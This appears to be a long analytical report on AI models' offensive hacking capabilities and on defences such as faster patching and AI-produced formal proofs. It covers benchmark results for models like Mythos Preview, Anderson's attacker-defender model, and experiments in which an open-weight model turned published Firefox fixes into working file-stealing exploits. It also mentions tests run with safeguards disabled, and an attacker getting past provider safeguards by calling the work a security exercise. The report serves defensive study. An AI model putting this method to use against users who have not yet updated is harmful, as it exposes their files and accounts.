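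Steady progress in programming could produce a by-product as sudden as the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181, because writing an exploit takes many steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish fewer than one exploit in a hundred. At 90% per step, it will finish about one in three.

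The by-product explanation is also compatible with the one about automatic checks. Developers can test ordinary programs automatically, and Montenegro argues that this is why models became good at coding. Mythos Preview could have learned to program from tasks with automatic checks and then applied that skill to hacking, without anyone training it to hack. Anthropic's statements neither confirm this nor rule it out.

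The supply of training material probably helped too. Schneier on Security notes that language models do best on material that resembles what they learned from, such as widely used open-source software. A great deal of this code is public, as are many of its past mistakes. By the same reasoning, results on Firefox or OpenBSD may overstate how well the model would do on a small company's private code for appointment software.

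### The whole attack happens on computers

Automatic checks can explain why a model is good at a task, but not why that skill is dangerous. Wei's best example of a checkable task is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones, a puzzle that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. A computer can test any proposed answer immediately, and nobody is harmed if the system gets very good at solving such puzzles. The same is true of most mathematics and ordinary programming. Hacking is different because it can give someone control over a system that other people depend on.

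A model can also use its hacking skill to cause harm without anyone doing physical work. A program can do all 32 steps in The Last Ones over a network. For an attack with a pathogen, the model would have to buy equipment or persuade a technician to follow its instructions. Little is lost when a hacking attempt fails, and the next one can start immediately. Wei says this speed is why AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

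Hacking skill leads most directly to harm with smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, because a working exploit is enough to steal the money. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated copies of contracts that real attackers had exploited. The test used 12 exploits, all reported after the models' training data ended, and gave each model eight tries at every contract. Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next-best model.

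Most attacks still need people at some point. A gang that locks a clinic's files has to negotiate with the clinic and collect the ransom. Attacks on physical equipment could also be harder for a model, but there is little evidence on this. The AI Security Institute's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

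When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it stressed how far the cost and expertise needed for an attack had fallen. It did not compare software with fields that need physical work. That comparison is an inference, though the simulated attacks support it.

### A danger that people can see and repair

Hacking also gave Anthropic unusually good evidence of its model's abilities. Carlini and colleagues note that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so each zero-day it finds is proof of real skill. Anthropic could report a flaw to the software's maker, wait for a patch and then publish the details for anyone to check. It did this with the OpenBSD flaw and with a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. Anthropic promised to publish the details of flaws that were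 still secret within 135 days of reporting them.

A lab could not do this with a pathogen. If its model designed a more dangerous virus, publishing the design would help attackers, and nobody could protect people by sending out a patch, as they can with software. Most of the evidence would have to stay secret, and outsiders would have to trust the lab's account. This difference helps explain why hacking was the first danger to produce such a public decision. It may also make AI models' hacking abilities seem further ahead of their abilities in biology than they are, because hacking is so much easier to demonstrate.

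One explanation, which Anthropic itself gives, is that defenders needed the model immediately. The company wrote that the abilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software". Mozilla, for example, had already sent hundreds of millions of Firefox users fixes for most of the problems that Opus 4.6 found. Anthropic could therefore choose a limited release of Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone or shelving it. A model that was exceptional only at designing weapons would have far fewer suitable customers.

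These two reasons explain why a lab with a model that was good at hacking could admit this openly and still use the model, but not how the model acquired that skill.

### How large the jump was

Some sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, because GPT-5.5 seemed to match them and was released without catastrophe. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

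Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many benchmarks had also become too easy to show differences between the best models.

Cheng and colleagues reported results from harder benchmarks that appeared in May. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Programs score each exploit without a human or AI judge, and they vary the layout of memory between runs so that a model cannot pass by hard-coding an answer. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this under the same conditions, though one did so on two flaws with the help of its own special software. ExploitGym has 898 old flaws from a wider range of programs and allows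 two hours for each. With some standard protections turned off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

The improvement in finding flaws is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was paying for its partners' use of the model, so part of the rise may have come from more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. According to the startup AISLE, some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

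The most discouraging result came from curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl's code, which the maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than those earlier tools, but they may simply have left little to find.

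Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. In finding flaws, its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. The two skills are connected because a model can confirm that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit for it. The biggest measured gain was in writing exploits, where success is easiest to check, as the explanation based on automatic checks predicts. But easily checked tasks also make the best benchmarks, so a similar gain elsewhere could have gone unmeasured.

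Models have improved much since then. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network so far. The Last Ones was weakly defended, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

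Runs also quickly became faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

These results weaken the objection that AI can break into only badly secured networks. However, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The network still had no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether one would have noticed the attack in time to stop it.

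## Why one flaw is enough for an attacker, and when proofs change that

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to break into Zero Energy, a simulated network, did not show that the network was secure. GPT-6 Astra later got in, and a single success would have been enough to prove that a way in existed.

An attacker can show that a system is vulnerable with one input that breaks it, but a defender who wants to show that it is secure has to know that no input will. Passing tests can't establish this, because an untested input might still fail. The photo component in the earlier example crashes on long captions. If each character can take 256 values, there are more than 10^700 possible captions of 300 characters, which is too many to test.

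A tester can instead try inputs at random. If a million of them cause no crash, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would. That is reassuring about accidents but not about attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Extensive automated testing had missed the FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found.

### Anderson's model

In the 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a hypothetical example to quantify the defender's problem. He imagined that Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, an attacker working for the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who has to stop him, has the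 source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

Paddy can expect to find one bug in a year. Brian finds about 10,000, but that is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times too high for the figures he chose. The correct numbers strengthen his argument.) Even after ten years, there would be only about a 10% chance that Brian had found that first bug, and Paddy would have found nine more.

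Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs mattered for security, Paddy would need 100 people instead of one, but together they would still do only a hundredth of Brian's work. A better compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, might remove a whole class of bugs at once, including overflows like the one in the photo component. Developers could also make the security-critical part of a system so small that they could find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that the makers of popular platforms would do this, because it would make applications harder to write and drive their developers away.

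### What happens when search gets cheaper

AI can make flaws cheaper to find for both sides. To see who gains, suppose a system has N flaws, and finding any particular one takes T hours of search on average. The attacker searches for h hours and the defender for H hours, and the defender immediately fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

N × (1 − e^(−h/T)) × e^(−H/T)

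The part in the first brackets is the chance that the attacker finds a given flaw, and the last part is the chance that the defender has missed it. The table keeps Anderson's figures (N = 1,000,000, h = 1,000 and H = 10,000,000) but makes search easier for both sides.

| Average hours to find a given flaw (T) | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Usable flaws |
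|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 million | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 10 million | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

At first, faster search helps the attacker, who finds ten times as many flaws while the defender still misses most of them. The attacker does best when T equals H, here 10 million hours. If search gets faster still, the defender soon finds nearly everything. With T at 1 million hours, Paddy would find 1,000 flaws in a year, but Brian would almost certainly have found and fixed them all.

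The number of hours Paddy needs to find a flaw follows the same pattern. With T at 1 billion hours, he needs about 1,000 hours to expect one usable flaw, so Brian works 10,000 times as many hours and still loses. With T at 10 million, Paddy needs only 27 hours. With T at 1 million, he needs more than 22,000 hours, or 22 years of his spare time. If Brian then raised his own effort from 10 million hours to 14 million, he could expect to leave less than one flaw in the system, and Paddy would probably find nothing usable however long he searched.

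Garfinkel and Dafoe reached a similar result in 2019 with a more general model. As Murphy and Stone summarise it, extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling" and also find it in simple models of ground invasions. They studied rising investment rather than faster search, but the formula above depends only on the ratios h/T and H/T, so making search ten times faster has the same effect as giving both sides ten times as many hours.

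It also matters which side gets more efficient search first. Suppose search becomes 100 times more efficient, so that T falls from 1 billion hours to 10 million. If both sides benefit, the attacker can expect 37 usable flaws. That number rises to 99 if only the attacker benefits, and falls to 0.4 if only the defender does. The simplest argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders the improvement first.

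### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that defenders fix flaws immediately is false, and Brian's discovery of a flaw does not stop Paddy from using it until a fix reaches users. Anderson joked that Brian would send so many bug reports that Microsoft would start ignoring them. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* reported that companies can now easily run many searches for flaws at once, and that checking, ranking and patching what the models find has become the slow part.

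Some people who find flaws do not want them fixed. Anderson gives the example of a US intelligence agency that finds a way to break into Windows. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its successful operations, while its superiors might never learn of foreign attacks it had failed to prevent. The time such an agency spends searching for flaws may therefore serve attack, even if its official job includes defence.

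The model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing and that new features can introduce new flaws. Suppose programmers add 50,000 flaws a year. Either Paddy or Brian will eventually find each one. Brian searches 10,000 times as much, so Paddy is first to find about one in every 10,000, or five a year. Faster search for both sides does not reduce this number, but Paddy's finds stay useful for less time because Brian finds the same flaws sooner. Brian takes about five weeks on average to find a given flaw when T is 1 million hours, and less than four days when T is 100,000 hours.

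Brian would do better to search new code before its release, when Paddy cannot yet see it. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a bug in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The bug was fixed before the new version came out.

The assumption of independent search is harder to judge. In the model, Paddy's discovery of a flaw makes it no more likely that Brian will find the same one. Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 privately held zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used bug records from browsers and other widely used software and estimated 15% to 20%. The difference may come from the kinds of flaws studied.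 Many people search popular browsers and report what they find, while someone building a private collection has reason to prefer flaws that are hard for others to find.

Both estimates are well above the 1% in Anderson's example but well below the level at which further progress in search starts to help defenders. In the model, that level is a 63% chance of the defender finding any given flaw within a year. If these rates are a fair guide to how thoroughly defenders were searching in 2017, search would have had to become 4 to 17 times more efficient for both sides to reach it. This is a rough estimate, partly because the rates came from before AI could do much of the searching.

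If Paddy and Brian use the same AI model, they may find the same flaws, which helps Brian if he searches first. But some flaws are harder to find than others, and that can favour Paddy. Suppose half of the million flaws take 1 million hours each to find and the other half take 1 billion hours each. Brian would remove nearly all the easy ones, but Paddy could still expect to find about 0.5 usable flaws a year from the hard half, ten times as many as in the last row of the table.

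### Alarms, layers and the historical record

Finding a usable flaw is often only the start of an attack. Once inside a network, an intruder has to avoid every alarm, because the defender may need to notice only one suspicious step. If each of the 32 steps in the simulated network The Last Ones had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, an attacker would get through them all unnoticed about 19% of the time.

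This reverses the usual advantage only if the defender is watching. Murphy and Stone cite industry surveys in which many companies had not installed standard intrusion detection software. Defenders may also have too little time to notice an attack, since one as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy could begin after a clinic's staff had gone home and finish before they returned.

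Layered defences can also force an attacker to find several flaws. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, for example, would have needed another flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. Murphy and Stone mention Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as an attack that needed several exploits.

Layers of defense help most when flaws are already scarce. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three independent layers has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through all three. If the chance is 90% per layer, the attacker gets through 73% of the time. Layers and cheaper flaw-finding by defenders therefore reinforce each other. But layers that share code help less, because one flaw may defeat more than one of them.

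A more general objection is that the balance between attack and defence has survived great technical change before. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor made the internet unusable. People who forecast a sudden change should explain why AI will have an effect that earlier advances did not.

One explanation, from Murphy and Stone's account of cybercrime, is that vulnerable companies always far outnumbered the people skilled enough to attack them, so the number of attacks depended mainly on the supply of attackers. Cheaper computers did little to increase that supply, but AI can do much of the skilled work. Past stability is therefore only weak evidence about what happens next, though it is a good reason to distrust predictions of collapse.

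Another possible reason for stability is that countries both attack and defend, so a new tool both helps and hurts each of them. But an essay from The Course Correct, a blog about risks from technology, explains why this might not keep the peace. If two rivals each find it easier to attack than to defend, both have a reason to strike first. A country with good hacking tools and poorly protected power stations could be in this position even if its rival has the same tools.

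### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification lets the defender cover all inputs without trying them one at a time. A proof about the photo component would begin with a precise statement of what the program must never do, which in this case is write outside the memory set aside for the caption.

The component copies a caption one character at a time in a loop. After the patch, it stops at 256 characters. The proof must show that, throughout the loop, the program has never copied more than 256 characters. This is true at the start, when it has copied none. If it is true before one pass through the loop, it is also true after that pass, because the program copies another character only when the count is below 256. It therefore holds for captions of any length, including ones nobody has thought to test. Without the patch, the argument about each pass would fail at the 257th character,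 which would show the person writing the proof where the flaw is.

Real programs have thousands of such steps, and a person could easily make a mistake in one. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean are programs that check each step mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an unusually good job for a language model. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

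Finding a proof that a defence holds can be very hard, but once a model has written one, a machine can check it. The defender then needs only one valid proof, just as the attacker needs only one working exploit. Montenegro's point that no easy test can show that a defence holds is therefore true of ordinary tests but not of proofs.

Proofs have been rare because they used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4's developers spent 20 person-years writing 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. They had made the security-critical part small, as Anderson suggested. At the same rate, a proof for Windows 2000, which Anderson put at 35 million lines, would have taken about 80,000 person-years.

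### Proofs for 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced proofs, produced with a company called Theorem, that cover far more software than seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. All were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to run fuzzers on open-source software.

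According to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic automatically turned those existing test programs, called fuzz tests, into formal statements for Claude to prove. A fuzz test runs the library on one input to see whether it crashes. The corresponding statement is that no input up to 64 megabytes will crash it. This meant nobody had to write a new description of correct behaviour for each library, which can take experts a long time.

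Claude proved such statements for 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program will finish normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing a check that its programmers wrote into it. Claude worked on the compiled machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

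OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files, where certain inputs could cause a buffer overflow like the one in the photo component. An attempt at a proof can therefore improve a library even before the proof is complete. However, an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws that the code's owners have not yet fixed.

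The proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The seL4 developers produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so 180 million would have taken them 18,000 person-years, but this comparison exaggerates the saving because a machine may write much longer proofs than a person would, and people still had to build the method that Claude used. It also leaves out the computing. The seL4 developers proved something much stronger, that their program does what its specification requires, while most of Anthropic's proofs show only that a library does not fail in certain ways.

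Even so, 123 libraries are far more than any team could plausibly have verified at seL4's pace. Other groups soon reported similar progress. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified code from the messaging service Signal. They proved several security properties, including that someone who later steals a user's keys cannot read that user's earlier messages. That property is much closer to what Signal's users care about than the absence of crashes.

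### What the proofs leave out

Anthropic's proofs apply only under particular conditions. The test programs run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most office computers have x86 processors, which use different instructions, so compiling the same library for them produces different machine code that the RISC-V proof does not cover.

This gap may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 Linux program eight days after Anthropic's announcement. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more computers use it.

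OpenNET lists other limits. The proofs do not cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. A fuzz test may also use a library differently from the programs that depend on it. If the clinics' appointment software calls a function that no test program uses, or passes a function input that the test program never would, the proof may not apply.

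A larger problem is that a program can satisfy its proof and still do the wrong thing. A library that always returned an empty photo would never crash, and neither would many deliberate backdoors. In 2024 a software engineer discovered a backdoor hidden in liblzma, a compression library on many Linux systems. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues have since used AI agents to prove that parts of the same library are free of memory errors (*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, 2026). Their proof is useful, but it would not by itself rule out a new backdoor in the rest of the library.

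Some proofs require more of a program. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, another compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Such a proof can catch errors that never cause a crash, but only if someone has correctly written down what the program should do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the main difficulty. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing what to prove and how to model the program. A proof checker cannot detect that a specification leaves out something important. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which has an interest in this view, but the new projects support it. Shlyakhtun and colleagues used 1,595 agent sessions on one part of liblzma, and people kept control of the specifications throughout. The Signal proofs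 run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which the checker does not check and people must. That is much less to read than the whole proof, but it is three times as long as the code of seL4.

Ordinary testing can help here. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a subset of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. The proof covered every program that the description allowed, but it could not show that the description was accurate. Checking that required a comparison with the standard version of Python, which Anthropic ran on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences were known special cases.

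In Anderson's model, a proof reduces N, the number of flaws, without anyone finding them individually, but only for some kinds of flaws in some of the code. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their main products to memory errors. If proofs removed 70% of the flaws in the model, the attacker's best result would fall from 37 usable flaws to 11, still more than he needs. He could also guess a password or exploit a bad setting.

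Proofs are therefore most valuable for small pieces of code that many systems share. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and making concrete plans to get people to use the verified versions. Developers also have to update a proof when they change the code. AI could make this routine, as automated testing is today, but only if it can repair an old proof with little effort after each change.

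Someone also has to be willing to pay for the proof. Anderson and Moore, in a survey of the economics of information security, observe that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get little reward for making their code stronger. A published proof could help, because a buyer could run the checker instead of trusting the seller, but the buyer would still need to know whether the proof covered the right property. Murphy and Stone expect that well-equipped technology companies may be able to use formal verification, but that most firms will keep running old software with few security staff. A clinic in that position depends on its suppliers to adopt verified components, and then still has to install the update.

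## Firefox: attacks built from published fixes

Almost all software lacks a proof of correctness, so its makers have to find flaws one at a time and get each fix to users. In spring 2026, Mozilla used AI to do this for Firefox on an unprecedented scale. That autumn, researchers used another AI model to turn Firefox's fixes into attacks on people who had not yet received them.

### 271 fixes in one release

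Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic pointed out that this was more than ten times the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of the flaws as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger them. Another 80 were moderate because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. Counting flaws from all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

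The rise from 22 to 271 reflects both a better model, Mythos Preview, and a new system that Mozilla built after Anthropic sent its first reports in February. The system assigned each copy of a model one file to search and had it write and run a test for every flaw it suspected. Mozilla then removed duplicates and passed the rest to its engineers. The system was already finding serious flaws with Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview arrived.

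Mozilla rates a memory error as high severity if AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous type of error, and it generally doesn't try to write an exploit. An attacker usually needs several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so the 180 bugs rated high are not 180 ways to break into a computer. One of those layers is the browser's sandbox. Researchers had repeatedly escaped it in a similar way, and before the AI search began, Mozilla had changed the design to block that whole approach. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the models had tried the same approach many times and failed.

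Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines miss, because an attacker can concentrate months of skilled work on a single flaw. Mythos Preview seemed able to find every kind of flaw that a person could, and it had found none that an elite researcher could not have. Since "the defects are finite", Mozilla expected that defenders could eventually find them all. In Anderson's example, Brian would at last search fast enough to leave Paddy almost nothing. But Mozilla warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as anyone could remove the old ones.

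### How a fix reveals the flaw

Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read its code, including changes made an hour ago. In the photo component from the earlier example, the patch adds a line that stops copying the caption at 256 characters. Someone who compares the old code with the new can guess that longer captions caused a problem. He then only has to work out what an attacker could do without that line, instead of searching the whole program for a flaw.

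To test how much this helps an AI model, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several of Anthropic's models 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with the versions of the engine from before and after each fix. Having both versions provides an automatic check, because an input that crashes the old version but not the new one has probably hit the right flaw. Mythos Preview found such inputs for 14 of the 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote working exploits for two. The tests used the engine by itself, so these exploits would not have taken over a complete browser.

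Mozilla published the fix for the first of those flaws 18 days before releasing the version of Firefox that contained it. The median wait for the 18 fixes was 19 days.

The patch gap therefore consists of the time between a fix appearing in public code and the release of an update, plus the time users take to install that update. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) uses the term only for the first period. During that period, even the most careful users are exposed because there is no update to install.

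Mozilla tries to make its security fixes hard to spot by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. It also usually keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months after the update. These measures worked reasonably well when an attacker needed an expert to read through a long list of changes and recognise the few that fixed security flaws, but a model can now read all of them.

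### An open-weight model attacks six versions

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with modest skills could use an open-weight model to exploit this first wait. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which used GLM 5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM 5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

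For each version of Firefox, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and only the information public on the day of that version's release. Epoch AI told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model then worked without help, deciding which changes concerned security and which flaws to use. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

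The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

That price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would bear some of that cost, plus the labour of setting everything up. But he would pay it only once, and each new version would then cost him about $1,000. Firefox has around 200 million users, so even the full $100,000 might be a good investment.

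In the most recent versions, the published fixes led the model to flaws that gave it some control over the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the file. The model got past them with a separate, unpublished flaw, which Cornelißen says it found again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but Cornelißen notes that nobody yet knows whether they would work against Firefox 159.

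Removing the extra flaw may have broken the whole chain, which is encouraging. But its discovery also weakens Mozilla's hope of finding every flaw soon. Six months after the 271 fixes, a serious flaw was still in the browser, and a model that was cheaper and less capable than the best ones could find it reliably.

Ament and colleagues told the model that the task was a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. No provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.ai's. Better safeguards at those companies would not stop an attacker with enough computing power to run an open-weight model himself.

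The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on it. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that an attacker can spend a lot of money on this method and get nothing.

### How long users are exposed

Mozilla has been shortening the wait between Firefox releases. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced in May that Mozilla would schedule an update every week instead of every two. In September, Mozilla began releasing major versions every two weeks instead of every four, according to *Transition in September 2026*.

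Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix just after one weekly release and ships it in the next. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit can use it for five to six and a half days before any user can install the fix. After that, the exploit still works against anyone who has not updated. The table shows how this worst case changes with the release schedule. The last row assumes the developers keep the fix private until the release, so the attacker cannot start work until then.

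| Release schedule | Days exposed before the release | Total for someone who updates one day later | Total for a firm that updates 60 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 26 to 27.5 | 27 to 28.5 | 86 to 87.5 |
| Every two weeks | 12 to 13.5 | 13 to 14.5 | 72 to 73.5 |
| Weekly | 5 to 6.5 | 6 to 7.5 | 65 to 66.5 |
| Twice a week | 1.5 to 3 | 2.5 to 4 | 61.5 to 63 |
| Any, with the fix kept private | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 58 to 59.5 |

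Faster releases help people who update quickly. Moving from weekly to twice-weekly releases cuts exposure roughly in half for someone who takes a day to update, but by only about 5% for a firm that takes 60 days. In 2020, Google began updating Chrome every two weeks, which cut the average wait for a fix from 35 days to about 15. It switched to weekly updates in 2023, and TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in August that it was testing two a week.

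The actual wait can be longer than the table shows. Meehan writes that Mozilla may skip a weekly release and that it sends each one out in stages. A fix also has to meet certain criteria before Mozilla adds it to a release between major versions. These precautions matter because an update that broke the browser for millions of people would lead some of them to stop updating.

Keeping fixes private helps more than any of the faster schedules in the table, and Ament and colleagues recommend it where possible. They also advise developers not to publish fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. But when an open-source project keeps a change private, outside volunteers can't review or test it.

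Fixes to closed-source software also become visible once they are released. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, but anyone can compare the compiled program before and after an update. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in compiled form. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with an open-weight model, but they expect such models to improve at it.

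After a release, how long users stay exposed depends on how fast the update spreads. Firefox downloads updates in the background, but they take effect only when the user restarts the browser, so someone who leaves it open for a week stays exposed all that time. Companies often delay updates to check for problems. As an example of fairly quick updating, Xiao and colleagues used the timetable of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. They calculated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

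Some organisations save time by patching the most dangerous flaws first, but the usual warnings may no longer identify them. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for at least one rated "unlikely".

### The PaperCut campaign

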